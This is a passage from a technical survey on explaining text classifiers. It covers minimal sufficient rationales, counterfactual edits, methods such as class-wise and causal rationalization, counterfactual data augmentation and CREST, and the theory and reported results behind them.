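Under the third rule, the rationale and the edit each have two words, but not necessarily the same two. The rationale could be "great" and "moving" while the edit replaces "moving" and "superb", so they share only "moving".

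All three rules require at least m of k relevant words. A minimal sufficient set then has m words, and a minimal change set has k − m + 1, because an edit must leave fewer than m in place. The two sizes add up to k + 1, but there are only k relevant words, so the sets must share at least one word. If a long review has ten words of praise and any three are enough for a positive prediction, a rationale needs three words but an edit must replace eight. A short rationale doesn't imply that a small edit will change the prediction.

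### When the contrast label matters

With more than two labels, the overlap proof still holds for an edit aimed at one particular label, because such an edit changes the prediction. But Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the full theorem applies only when a change to any other label counts.

Suppose a program is asked about a clean pillow case that is not in use. It answers "drawer", but it would answer "bed" for a clean one in use and "laundry hamper" for any dirty one. Considering only edits towards "bed" gives the change set {not}. The smallest set that shares a word with it is also {not}, but keeping "not" doesn't guarantee "drawer", because replacing "clean" with "dirty" would change the answer to "laundry hamper". The sufficient set is {clean, not}, and finding it requires edits towards both alternatives.

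### How many explanations one prediction has

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal set of both kinds for each record in six tabular datasets, 17,811 predictions in all. The classifiers were tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

On the Lending loan data, each prediction had an average of 1.8 minimal sufficient sets and 2.0 minimal change sets. On the German credit data, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8, so a person shown one sufficient set for a German credit decision would see one of about 59 explanations that meet the same definition.

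Sufficient sets averaged between 1.9 and 7.5 features, depending on the dataset, and change sets averaged between 1.4 and 3.6. Most of these predictions therefore seem closer to "not bad" than to the review with two independent words of praise. Film reviews may well be different, because reviewers tend to repeat their verdict.

### Why trained rationalizers escape the theorem

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) writes the usual design as a formula. With g for the selector and p for the predictor, the label of a text x is

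f(x) = p(g(x) ⊙ x)

where g(x) is the mask and ⊙ drops the words that the mask sets to 0. The formula shows two ways in which a rationale can fail to be a sufficient set.

First, the predictor needs to produce the right label only when the other positions are blank, while a sufficient set has to fix the label whatever words those positions hold. Consider another nine-word text with "great" in fourth place: "Nobody calls this great and everyone says it's terrible". Any competent classifier would label it negative, so "great" is not a sufficient set for that classifier, even if a predictor that receives only "great" outputs "positive". The toy rule avoids this problem because it depends only on the words "great" and "superb".

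Second, the text appears twice in the formula because the selector reads all of it. Suppose a selector keeps only the word with the highest score, and the scores are 2.5 for "forgettable", 2.0 for "great", 1.5 for "superb" and 1.0 for "dull". The predictor then labels the word it receives as praise or criticism. If "great" can change only to "dull" and "superb" only to "forgettable", there are four possible reviews:

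| Acting | Score | Word kept | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | superb | great | positive |
| dull | superb | superb | positive |
| great | forgettable | forgettable | negative |
| dull | forgettable | forgettable | negative |

The rationale for the original review is "great", but replacing "great" never changes the label, whereas replacing "superb" always does. For the system as a whole, {superb} is the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal change set. The theorem still holds, but the rationale isn't one of the sets it describes.

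The claim that unselected words have no influence is true only of the predictor, and only while the mask stays the same. If an edit replaces only unselected words and the label changes, the mask must have changed, because otherwise the predictor would have received the same input. A tester can check this by comparing the masks before and after the edit.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often replacing a word in the text changes the rationale. About 30% of their replacements did, though they were not designed to disrupt it. In a model they call CR, more than 70% of the changes in selection came from replacing a word other than the one whose selection changed, often one five or more positions away. Selections of adjectives and adverbs were more stable than those of nouns and verbs, which is reassuring for sentiment classifiers. These figures don't measure how often the label changed, and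 a selector can switch from one word of praise to another without affecting the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg raised a related objection, which *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarizes. A selector can predict the label itself and then pick words that lead the predictor to it, even without a meaningless code such as a full stop. They propose that the model classify the full text first and then add words to a rationale until those words alone give the same label. The selector would then no longer determine the label, but the classifier would still use the unselected words, so editing them could change the label.

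The theorem also does not apply to edits that insert words, because it assumes that every text has the same positions. "The acting is hardly great and the score is hardly superb" keeps all nine original words and adds "hardly" twice. This makes the review negative without replacing any word that a rationale could share. One fix is to treat each gap between words as a position that is normally empty. A sufficient set might then include the empty gap before "great", which an ordinary mask cannot show.

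### Enough on average

The strict definition allows any replacement, including very unlikely ones. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) uses probabilities instead. For a condition c and a label y, sufficiency is the probability of y when c holds, and necessity is the probability that c holds when the label is y. The paper compares the two measures to precision and recall.

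Under the rule that requires "great" or "superb", every text with "great" is positive, so the word's sufficiency is 1. If each word appears independently in half of the sampled texts, two of the three equally likely combinations that give a positive label contain "great", so its necessity is 0.67. Despite this necessity score, replacing "great" would not change the label of the original review, because "superb" would still be there.

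*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficient and necessary sets of features using a model's average output. A set is sufficient if keeping it and drawing the remaining features at random gives an average output within a chosen tolerance ε of the original output. A set is necessary if drawing it at random and keeping the remaining features gives an average output within ε of a baseline, which is the average output when all features are random.

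The paper proves that the two sets must overlap under two conditions. The tolerance must be less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline, and at least one of the sets must keep its property when it gains more features. Strict sufficient sets meet the second condition automatically, but averages can shift when more features are fixed. Here is the argument for a sufficient set S that keeps its property and a necessary set N:

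1. If S and N had no feature in common, everything outside N would include S.
2. Keeping everything outside N would then give an average within ε of the original output, because S remains sufficient when it gains features.
3. The same average must be within ε of the baseline, because N is necessary.
4. The original output and the baseline would be at most 2ε apart, which contradicts the first condition.

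With an output of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.50, the proof works for any tolerance below 0.225.

If the necessary set contains the sufficient set, and each keeps its property when words are added, then the necessary set is also sufficient. In the film review, the necessary set {great, superb} contains the sufficient set {great}, so it is both necessary and sufficient.

Experiments with images produced the same pattern. In brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient sets covered one or two of them but never all, while the necessary sets included at least part of each one. In photographs of smiling faces, the sufficient set was the smile. When an image generator replaced only that area, it consistently produced another smile, because the rest of the face still suggested one. The necessary set also included features such as the eyes and dimples, and when the generator replaced all of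 these, half the new faces were not smiling.

The results depend on where the random features come from, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose each praise word in the film review appears in 10% of the random texts. With no words kept, the baseline is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and keeping "great" raises the average to 1. If the texts come from glowing reviews in which each word appears 90% of the time, the baseline is already 0.99, so the empty set would count as sufficient with a tolerance of 0.1.

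### Highly ranked features

Many methods give each feature a score instead of choosing a set. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal et al., 2021) tests such scores, starting with a model that answers "yes" if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. When both features are 1, the total is 0.55. A scoring method ranks x₁ far above x₂ because its weight is larger. But lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 is enough to change the answer. Each feature alone is therefore a change set, so by the theorem every sufficient set must contain both, despite the difference in their scores.

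The main experiment used three tabular datasets about income or credit and two popular scoring methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features. For 200 test cases per dataset, Mothilal and Tan tested each of the three highest-ranked features separately. To test necessity, they let only that feature change and counted how often a search found inputs with a different prediction. To test sufficiency, they fixed that feature and let all the others change.

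On the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing one of the top three changed the prediction less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing features outside the top three changed it almost every time. Holding a top feature fixed in this data or the Adult-Income data prevented hardly any changes of prediction, so measured sufficiency was close to zero. Loan grade in the LendingClub data was an exception. When the search had to find only one change per case, altering LIME's top feature, usually the grade, nearly always changed the prediction, but sufficiency still stayed below 20%.

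These results don't show that the top features are irrelevant. In the review that needs two of three praise words, "great" would fail both tests, since replacing it alone doesn't change the label and keeping it alone doesn't guarantee the label. But "great" belongs to two of the three minimal sets of each kind. The German credit comparison is also uneven, because the search could change 17 features outside the top three but only one of those three.

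A fairer test for a rationale treats the selected features as a group, and Mothilal and Tan also ran this version. Letting the top three features change together made it easier to change the prediction, though the search still sometimes failed when it had to find several changes. Sufficiency remained low when they fixed all three. Even a list of several top features is therefore not a substitute for a sufficient set.

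### Changes that hold across a region

A change set guarantees a different label for only one edited text. Suppose a classifier labels "not bad" and "really good" positive, and "really bad" and "not good" negative. Replacing "not" with "really" in "The film is not bad" changes the label to negative, but only if "bad" stays. Replacing "bad" with "good" as well makes the label positive again.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add this missing information. Their explanations list the features to change, their new values and the features that must stay the same. All other features can then take any value without undoing the new prediction. The method works as follows:

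1. Start with every feature free to change. Fix the features to their original values one at a time, keeping each one fixed as long as some other prediction remains possible. The features that are still free at the end form a minimal change set.
2. Take an input that changes only those features and gets a new prediction.
3. Keep the changed features at their new values and release the others one at a time, as long as the new prediction remains certain. The unchanged features that cannot be released must stay fixed.

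In the film example, the first two steps might replace "not" with "really". The third step releases "the", "film" and "is" but keeps "bad".

If an edit is minimal, every strictly sufficient rationale for the edited text's new label contains all the changed words. If a rationale omitted one of them, restoring the original word would keep the new label, so the edit would not be minimal. A strictly sufficient rationale for the edited text can therefore reveal unnecessary changes.

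Ignatiev and colleagues applied this check to DiCE, a widely used method for finding counterfactuals in tabular data that does not guarantee minimal changes. They calculated a minimal sufficient set for each input that DiCE had altered. The set omitted at least one changed feature in 22.6% of cases for tree ensembles and 9.2% for neural networks.

The tests covered 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets, with between 7 and 60 features each. The table gives averages:

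| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features in a minimal sufficient set for the original prediction | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| Features changed | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features that must stay fixed after the change | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Share of features free to take any value | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Share of guarantees that cover only a single input | 0.2% | 21.8% |

The changes are about equally small for both kinds of model, but the guarantees for neural networks are much narrower. In about a fifth of cases, they cover only the one altered input. The sufficient sets are also long for datasets that averaged 27 features. At least for neural networks, strict sufficiency may therefore conflict with the small word budgets that make rationales easy to read.

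### From small networks to language models

The neural networks in these tests had at most 1,121 parameters. The standard smaller version of BERT has about 110 million, roughly 100,000 times as many. It also has far more possible inputs. With 10,000 candidate words for each of its nine positions, the short film review has 10³⁶ possible versions.

Exact methods translate the classifier into logical or numerical constraints, then use a solver to find an input that changes the prediction or prove that none exists, so they do not have to try every version. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that theoretical hardness is a poor guide to practice, since modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. He also lists classifiers for which finding one explanation is provably fast, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers.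 Neither point shows that exact methods scale to large language models. In the 2026 tests, finding one guaranteed change took an average of 0.3 seconds for the small networks. Listing all the closest changes was much harder even for tree ensembles, and 428 of the 3,755 searches exceeded the five-minute limit.

Researchers have applied exact methods to text as well. La Malfa, Michelmore and colleagues, in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), use hitting sets to search for the cheapest sufficient set of words. For the review "A great, moving and superb film", where two of the three praise words are enough and every word costs the same, such a search could go like this:

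| Change sets found so far | Smallest set that touches them all | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| {great, superb} | {great} | fails: replacing "moving" and "superb" changes the label |
| {great, superb}, {moving, superb} | {superb} | fails: replacing "great" and "moving" changes the label |
| all three pairs | {great, moving} | no replacement of the other words changes the label |

The search finds a sufficient set after three checks, without listing all the sufficient sets. The last check is the difficult one for a large model because it has to rule out every possible replacement. An editor such as MiCE can't do that, since its failure to find an edit doesn't prove that none exists. But it can prove that a rationale is not a sufficient set by finding a single edit that changes the label while keeping every word of the rationale in place.

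## Rationales trained with counterfactual evidence

An edit can show that a trained model's rationale is not sufficient. Some methods use counterfactual evidence earlier, while the selector is still learning which words to keep. They use the word "counterfactual" for different things:

- In class-wise rationalization, a counterfactual rationale is a set of words that supports a label the text does not have. The text itself stays the same.
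- In counterfactual data augmentation, a program rewrites training texts so that they fit a different label.
- In causal rationalization, a counterfactual selection is a mask with one word taken out.

### Finding evidence for both labels

A favourable review may also contain criticism, but the 2016 design selects a rationale for only one label. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train a model to select words for every label, correct or not. In the positive review "The acting is superb and the score is moving, but the plot is thin", the factual rationale for the positive label could be "superb", and the counterfactual rationale for the negative label could be "thin".

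A counterfactual edit of this review would probably replace "superb" and "moving" but keep "thin", because "thin" already supports the contrast label. The counterfactual rationale therefore contains a word that the edit would keep.

For the label "positive", training is a game between three players:

1. The factual selector picks words from positive reviews.
2. The counterfactual selector picks words from negative reviews.
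3. The discriminator receives one of these selections and estimates the probability d that it came from a positive review.

The discriminator's loss is −log d for a selection from a positive review and −log(1 − d) for one from a negative review. Both selectors are trained to raise d, so the factual selector is rewarded when the discriminator is right and the counterfactual selector is rewarded when it is wrong. A second game, with the labels swapped, trains the model to find evidence for "negative".

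### Why full stops are a losing choice

Chang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which word order doesn't matter, words occur independently of each other within each label, and the selectors decide on each word separately. They prove that the counterfactual selector does best by keeping each word as often as the factual selector does, or as close to that as its own texts allow. If the factual selector keeps a word in a share p of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share Q of negative reviews, the counterfactual selector should keep it in a share min(p, Q) of the negative reviews.

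The table shows this with invented frequencies and equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The factual selector keeps each word wherever it can:

| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Kept by factual selector | Kept by counterfactual selector | Discriminator's estimate of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| superb | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
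| thin | 5% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

If the factual selector picks full stops, the counterfactual selector can pick them too, and the discriminator does no better than chance. The counterfactual selector can't do the same with "superb", because few negative reviews contain the word. The factual selector therefore does best by picking words that are more common under its own label. If it can keep only a few words, it selects the set most informative about that label, by a measure closely related to mutual information.

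Chang and colleagues conclude that the method does not degenerate. But their proof covers only the simplified case, whereas real selectors read the whole text before choosing. The method also does not protect against misleading patterns in the data, such as the link between praise for a beer's taste and a high smell rating.

### Testing pros and cons on people

The experiments used beer and hotel reviews with two labels, and the selectors kept about 10% of the words. Crowd workers also saw 100 reviews per task with every word except the selected ones blocked out, and guessed both the label and the aspect. Random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. A counterfactual rationale succeeded if the worker chose the right aspect and the wrong label.

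| Task | Overlap F1: 2016 design | Overlap F1: class-wise | Factual success: 2016 design | Factual success: class-wise | Counterfactual success: class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 54% | 59% | 41% |
| Beer smell | 57.3 | 40.1 | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Beer palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 50% | 68% | 43% |
| Hotel location | 48.6 | 51.7 | 66% | 74% | 41% |
| Hotel service | 39.1 | 41.1 | 71% | 78% | 36% |
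| Hotel cleanliness | 33.0 | 33.9 | 40% | 52% | 8% |

The class-wise method matched human annotations slightly better on five tasks and much worse on beer smell. Chang and colleagues suspect that the annotated passages about smell often mix praise and criticism, so a selector that selects only one of them misses part of the passage.

The last column doesn't support the claim in MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Class-wise rationalization*, a summary of the work for general readers, that the success rate with counterfactual rationales is very high. On beer smell and hotel cleanliness, the counterfactual rationales did worse than random guessing. They led about 60% of workers to choose the wrong label, but fewer than 20% identified the aspect, so the selector had often picked out criticism of something else. In one review of a good-looking beer, the evidence against its appearance was "really light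 body like water", which described how the beer felt in the mouth.

Whether selected words mislead a reader is also a questionable test of whether they are evidence. The instructions warned workers that a blocked word might be a negation, such as the "not" in "This is not bad". The word "bad" then looks like criticism only because the selector left out "not".

### Rewriting the training reviews

Class-wise rationalization does not remove misleading patterns from the data. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, try to remove them by adding rewritten reviews. A first rationale model selects the words that seem to determine the label, and a generative model replaces them with words for the opposite label. A second rationale model then trains on both the original and rewritten reviews. These rewrites need no human editor, unlike the film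 reviews that crowd workers revised.

Suppose the label is a beer's smell rating, and reviewers who like the smell usually like the taste too. The table counts reviews that praise the taste, assuming that the program always rewrites the words about smell and leaves the taste alone:

| | Smell label positive | Smell label negative |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Rewritten reviews | 15 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
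| Together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

In the original reviews, the taste carries 0.39 bits of information about the smell label. In the combined data it carries none, while the words about smell still predict the label as well as before. Keeping praise for the taste therefore no longer helps the selector predict the label.

But the first model makes mistakes. If it selects the taste sentence, the program rewrites that and flips the label, so the new label contradicts what the review says about the smell. The extra data is useful only if the taste loses more information about the label than the smell does:

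(loss of information from taste) − (loss of information from smell) > 0

### Repeating the rewriting

Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, reason that if the second selector makes fewer mistakes than the first, it should also produce better rewrites. They repeat the process:

1. Train a selector on the current data. In the first round, these are the original reviews.
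2. Use the selector to pick one sentence from an original review, and replace it with a selected sentence from a review with the opposite label.
3. Combine the rewritten reviews with original ones and train another selector.
4. Stop when further training on the new data no longer improves the selector.

Swapping whole sentences avoids training a generative model in every round. The replacements come only from reviews that the model classified correctly, and only from the 10% for each label where it was most confident.

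Swapping also makes some mistakes less harmful. Take the review "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the selector wrongly picks the taste sentence, the program may still replace it with "It smells terrible." The new review contradicts itself, but it does less damage than a review labeled negative for smell that says the beer smells great and tastes terrible, which would train the next selector to rely on taste.

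Plyler and Chi model the process with one smell sentence and one taste sentence per review. Let α be the share of reviews in which the selector picks the wrong sentence, and assume that the replacement sentences are wrong equally often. If the smell sentence originally agrees with the label with probability p₁ and the taste sentence with probability p₂, the combined data has these probabilities:

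- smell: (1 − α) · p₁ + α · 0.5
- taste: α · p₂ + (1 − α) · 0.5

In their example, p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.85, and the first selector's error rate is 27%:

| Data | Smell agrees with label | Taste agrees with label | Information from smell | Information from taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 90% | 85% | 0.531 bits | 0.390 bits |
| After one round, α = 27% | 79% | 59% | 0.262 bits | 0.026 bits |
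| With an error-free selector | 90% | 50% | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |

After one round, the smell has lost 0.269 bits and the taste 0.364, so the rewriting meets the condition. With these numbers, it would meet the condition for any error rate below about 37%. The next selector makes fewer mistakes because its choice is easier, which brings the data closer to the last row.

Plyler and Chi prove that the error rate keeps falling if it starts below a certain threshold and the selector has enough examples. Above the threshold, the error rate rises because each round weakens the link between smell and label, until the selector settles on the taste. The method can therefore correct a mediocre selector, but not one that mostly picks the wrong sentence.

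### What repetition gained

The experiments used beer reviews with their natural correlations, unlike the less correlated reviews that Lei and colleagues had chosen. They also used hotel reviews and two sets of reviews written by a language model, one about headphones and one about restaurants. The table gives precision, the share of selected sentences that carry human marks (or certain keywords, for the generated reviews), as the average of three runs with the standard deviation in brackets:

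| Task | 2016 training goal | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 47.5 (21.3) | 62.9 (23.1) | 66.6 (17.5) |
| Beer smell | 56.0 (10.8) | 77.8 (11.9) | 93.6 (2.8) |
| Beer palate | 23.1 (3.9) | 24.7 (5.4) | 37.6 (21.0) |
| Hotel location | 71.0 (4.1) | 84.7 (2.2) | 88.0 (0.8) |
| Hotel service | 66.8 (4.3) | 70.0 (5.4) | 74.0 (4.5) |
| Hotel cleanliness | 55.8 (2.7) | 53.9 (15.7) | 56.0 (17.1) |
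| Headphone connectivity | 50.3 (8.9) | 57.9 (7.6) | 63.2 (5.2) |
| Restaurants | 54.6 (5.0) | 51.5 (11.7) | 57.4 (17.2) |

Repeated rounds had the best average on every task, but the gains are convincing only for beer smell and hotel location. On the other tasks, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the restaurant reviews, two runs ended up selecting sentences about food and one selected sentences about another aspect. A loop that reinforces whatever the early selectors pick could well produce this kind of split.

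The rewriting doesn't stop the selector from encoding the label for the predictor. In most cases, training eventually produced a selector that picked the first sentence for one label and a different sentence for the other label. Plyler and Chi had to discard saved versions of the model in which the chosen positions differed too much between labels.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

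Causal rationalization changes the selector's reward and leaves the training texts alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, reward the selector for words that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. They measure this by the probability that the text would have label y with the selected words in place and a different label if the selection changed:

PNS = P(Y(kept) = y and Y(changed) ≠ y | text)

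Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text at once, but each has its own probability, and these two probabilities set a lower bound:

PNS ≥ max(0, P(y | kept) − P(y | changed))

Suppose the label has a probability of 0.9 with the words intact and 0.3 with them replaced. Out of 100 cases, 90 would have the label with the words intact, and 30 would have it with the words replaced. Even if all 30 are among the 90, the other 60 have the label only with the words intact. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is therefore at least 0.6.

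The bound depends on two assumptions, and a third makes it exact:

- Consistency: setting the mask by hand gives the same label as when the selector produces that mask itself.
- Ignorability: once the text is known, no hidden factor affects both the selection and the label.
- Monotonicity: changing a correct selection never turns a wrong label into the right one. With this assumption, the value in the example is exactly 0.6.

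Zhang and colleagues don't rely on monotonicity in training, because it may not hold while the model is still learning.

### From the bound to a training reward

The program applies the bound to one selected word at a time. It drops the word from the mask, keeps the rest, and compares the predictor's probabilities for the true label before and after. For a whole rationale, Zhang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the values, so a single useless word brings the score down to 0. If a predictor needs only one of the words "great" and "superb", a rationale with just "great" can score well, but a rationale with both scores about 0 because dropping either word doesn't change the probability.

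This "necessity" is weaker than it sounds, because the mask already hides "superb", which would keep the full review positive without "great".

In training, the model minimizes

prediction loss + λ · size penalty − μ · average of log(1 + bound)

Adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero, but it also means that a useless word no longer cancels the reward for the others. The program tests only a random sample of the selected words because each test requires another prediction. Even so, the method requires a lot of computation for long texts.

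A more basic problem is that the probabilities come from the predictor. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as evidence for the label "positive", removing the full stop will lower the probability of that label, so the full stop will get a high score. The bound measures what the predictor depends on, which need not be what causes the label in the world.

### Results with and without planted punctuation

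For a test outside the training distribution, Zhang and colleagues added a misleading clue to the beer reviews used for training and validation. They put a comma at the start of 80% of the positive reviews and a full stop at the start of the other 20%, and reversed the percentages for negative reviews. They added no punctuation to the test reviews.

The table gives overlap F1, with prediction accuracy in brackets. The bottleneck method is the same model without the causal reward, which makes it the most informative comparison:

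| Test | 2016 design | Bottleneck method | *Invariant Rationalization* | With causal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, ordinary training | 20.0 (91.0%) | 26.8 (92.2%) | 26.7 (94.0%) | 28.0 (93.1%) |
| Smell, ordinary training | 27.6 (82.4%) | 30.1 (83.5%) | 28.3 (84.3%) | 39.0 (86.6%) |
| Palate, ordinary training | 22.8 (74.0%) | 23.6 (74.3%) | 23.8 (76.8%) | 26.5 (75.7%) |
| Smell, planted punctuation | 18.4 (79.0%) | 20.1 (80.2%) | 27.9 (84.0%) | 37.8 (85.0%) |
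| Palate, planted punctuation | 18.6 (72.0%) | 21.6 (75.2%) | 22.5 (76.5%) | 23.8 (73.0%) |

With ordinary training, the causal reward helped a lot on smell and only a little on the other two aspects. With planted punctuation, the bottleneck method selected 97.6% of the planted marks on smell, versus 37.9% with the causal reward. On palate, the share fell from 23.2% to 3.0%, but test accuracy also fell, from 75.2% to 73.0%.

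One possible reason the reward helps, even though it can also favour a full stop, is that the planted clue was unreliable. For a comma that is right 80% of the time, the reward is at most about 0.3 if dropping the comma returns the predictor to 50% accuracy. For praise that is right 95% of the time, the reward can reach 0.45. This explanation would not apply to a code the selector invents, because such a code can be right almost every time.

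### Does counterfactual training data help?

Adding edited texts to the training data has a mixed record outside rationale extraction. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested it on SNLI, a large collection of premise–hypothesis pairs. Models trained with edited pairs generalized no better than models trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs, and they could be less robust on challenging examples. Matching the numbers matters because the money spent on human edits could instead buy more ordinary data.

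The editing habits that Joshi and He described may explain this, since a classifier can learn to ignore useful evidence that editors leave unchanged. Suppose an editor makes a film review negative by replacing "great" with "dreadful" but leaves "superb" in place. The word "superb" now occurs once under each label, so training on the pair encourages the classifier to ignore it. The process that breaks the link between taste and the smell label can therefore also break links that a classifier needs. Joshi and He also found that edits can strengthen misleading patterns already in the data.

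Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, defend human edits with a different test. They reason that noise in the words that determine the label should make a classifier worse on texts from any source, while noise in the other words should make it relatively better on texts from new sources. The words that people had edited showed this pattern clearly. This is good evidence that editors find relevant words, which Joshi and He don't dispute. They object that editors miss other relevant words.

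*PairCFR* (2024) addresses that complaint more directly. It trains the classifier on original texts together with their edits, and adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. This is meant to make the classifier use more of the text than the edited words. The training data is still small, with 2,266 original SNLI pairs and 9,064 edits.

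*AutoCAD* (2022) generates edits automatically and keeps those that a classifier assigns to the intended label, which makes it easier to produce many of them. The classifier's prediction can flip even when an edit doesn't change the text's true label, so an edit like the "soundtrack" one could enter the training data with the wrong label.

The iterative method has a similar weakness. Its replacement sentences come from the reviews the model already classifies most confidently, so they may repeat the same few phrases. Joshi and He identify this lack of variety as the main limit on edited data. The gains on beer smell and hotel location show that rewriting can help a selector find the right sentences. They are not evidence against Huang and colleagues' findings, because Plyler and Chi report rationale precision, not label accuracy, and test on reviews from the same sources as the training data.

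## CREST: one system for rationales and counterfactual edits

CREST (ContRastive Edits with Sparse raTionalization) uses a rationale to decide which words of a text to rewrite, then uses the rewritten texts to train a better rationalizer. Treviso and colleagues ran both steps on the small version of T5 in 2023, so their results provide little evidence of what a current language model could do.

### From a rationale to an edit

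CREST takes its selector from SPECTRA, which picks words under a fixed budget without random draws, and its editor from MiCE. With a budget of 30%, it could rewrite "The acting is great and the score is superb" as follows:

1. A SPECTRA rationalizer, already trained on film reviews, selects a rationale. Thirty percent of nine words is 2.7, which rounds up to three, so it may keep at most three words. Suppose it keeps "great" and "superb".
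2. The program removes these words, which leaves "The acting is ___ and the score is ___".
3. It puts the contrast label, "negative", in front of the text.
4. The editor fills the gaps and might write "The acting is dull and the score is far too loud".

MiCE chooses words by their gradients and keeps trying edits until the classifier changes its prediction. CREST masks the rationale once and doesn't search over edits, so it takes less compute, but its four steps don't guarantee that the edit gets the new label.

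The editor can fill a gap with more words than the mask removed. In the example, the mask covers two of the nine words, or 22%, but the edit replaces those two words and adds two more, which gives a distance of 4/9, or 0.44.

One of the real reviews calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash". CREST changed these phrases to "worth seeing" and "very funny", but both CREST and MiCE kept the writer's remark about being "still screwed up from it" 17 years later. Longer reviews caused more problems. In a review of a comedy with Walter Matthau as Einstein, CREST wrote that the acting was "unhau" and added references to zombies and a junkie. MiCE's version was also garbled.

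### More valid edits, but larger ones

To measure validity, Treviso and colleagues used a ready-made RoBERTa classifier for each dataset as the judge. The table compares CREST with MiCE and with the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. SNLI is the collection of premise–hypothesis pairs:

| Method | IMDB validity | IMDB distance | SNLI validity | SNLI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
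| Human edits | 93.44% | 0.14 | 93.88% | 0.42 |
| MiCE with binary search | 72.13% | 0.20 | 76.17% | 0.35 |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.80% | 0.39 | 77.26% | 0.40 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.20% | 0.65 | 84.48% | 0.52 |
| CREST, 30% budget | 75.82% | 0.33 | 75.45% | 0.29 |
| CREST, 50% budget | 93.24% | 0.66 | 81.23% | 0.41 |

On IMDB, CREST matches the human edits in validity when given the larger budget, but its edit distance doubles from 0.33 to 0.66. The original reviews average 184 tokens, so a distance of 0.66 means about 120 changes per review, compared with about 26 for the human edits.

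With 30% of the words masked, choosing them by rationale (CREST) instead of by gradient (MiCE) made little difference to validity. With 50% masked, CREST's validity on IMDB was ten points higher than MiCE's, at almost the same edit distance. On SNLI, MiCE had the highest validity of any automatic method, but its edits were also the largest. When both methods had an edit distance of about 0.40, CREST's validity was 81% and MiCE's was 77%.

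The 72.13% for MiCE is well below the flip rate of 100% that Ross and colleagues had reported, but they measured that rate on the classifier that MiCE uses during its search, whereas the 72.13% comes from a separate classifier. Treviso and colleagues also changed MiCE for the comparison by replacing its RoBERTa classifier with one based on T5, using a smaller editor and switching off its separate filter for invalid edits. The binary search still used the classifier to decide how much to mask. Their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the new measure and how much from the weaker system.

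### What the trade-off says about minimality

Treviso and colleagues conclude that requiring the smallest possible edit lowers the edit's quality. One reason could be that MiCE stops as soon as its own classifier's prediction changes. If an edit raises the probability of "negative" to just 51%, another classifier with slightly different weights may still label the text positive. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) compared several editing methods on one BERT classifier and found that only MiCE produced a noticeable number of edits with a probability close to 50%.

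The human edits were as valid as CREST's largest edits with about a fifth of the changes, so the trade-off is not a general fact about text. A weak editor has to change more words because it can't find the few that would be enough. Treviso and colleagues also found that, at low budgets, fine-tuning the editor on a few human edits improved validity without making the text less fluent, which fits this explanation.

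How far an edit can depart from the original review depends on its purpose. A new training example mainly needs the right label, so changing half the review does little harm. An explanation has to narrow down which words mattered. With about 120 changes in a review, any of them could have caused the new label, and most may have been unnecessary.

The validity figures also depend on the judge. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people who labelled edits written by language models. Judges fine-tuned on the same dataset often agreed poorly with people, even though they classified ordinary texts best. The best judges came from a different model family than the editor and had no such fine-tuning, but even the best one differed from the human results by an average of 22.78 percentage points. CREST's judges were fine-tuned this way. Its edits are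 of a different type, so the size of the error may not carry over, but a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### What human raters and a second test found

In a small human study, two people rated 50 film reviews and two others rated 50 inference pairs, without knowing where each edit came from. CREST and MiCE both masked 50% of the text. The table gives average ratings out of 5:

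| Edits by | IMDB validity | IMDB naturalness | SNLI validity | SNLI naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.60 | 4.36 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| CREST | 4.06 | 3.44 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| MiCE | 2.76 | 2.29 | 4.35 | 4.71 |

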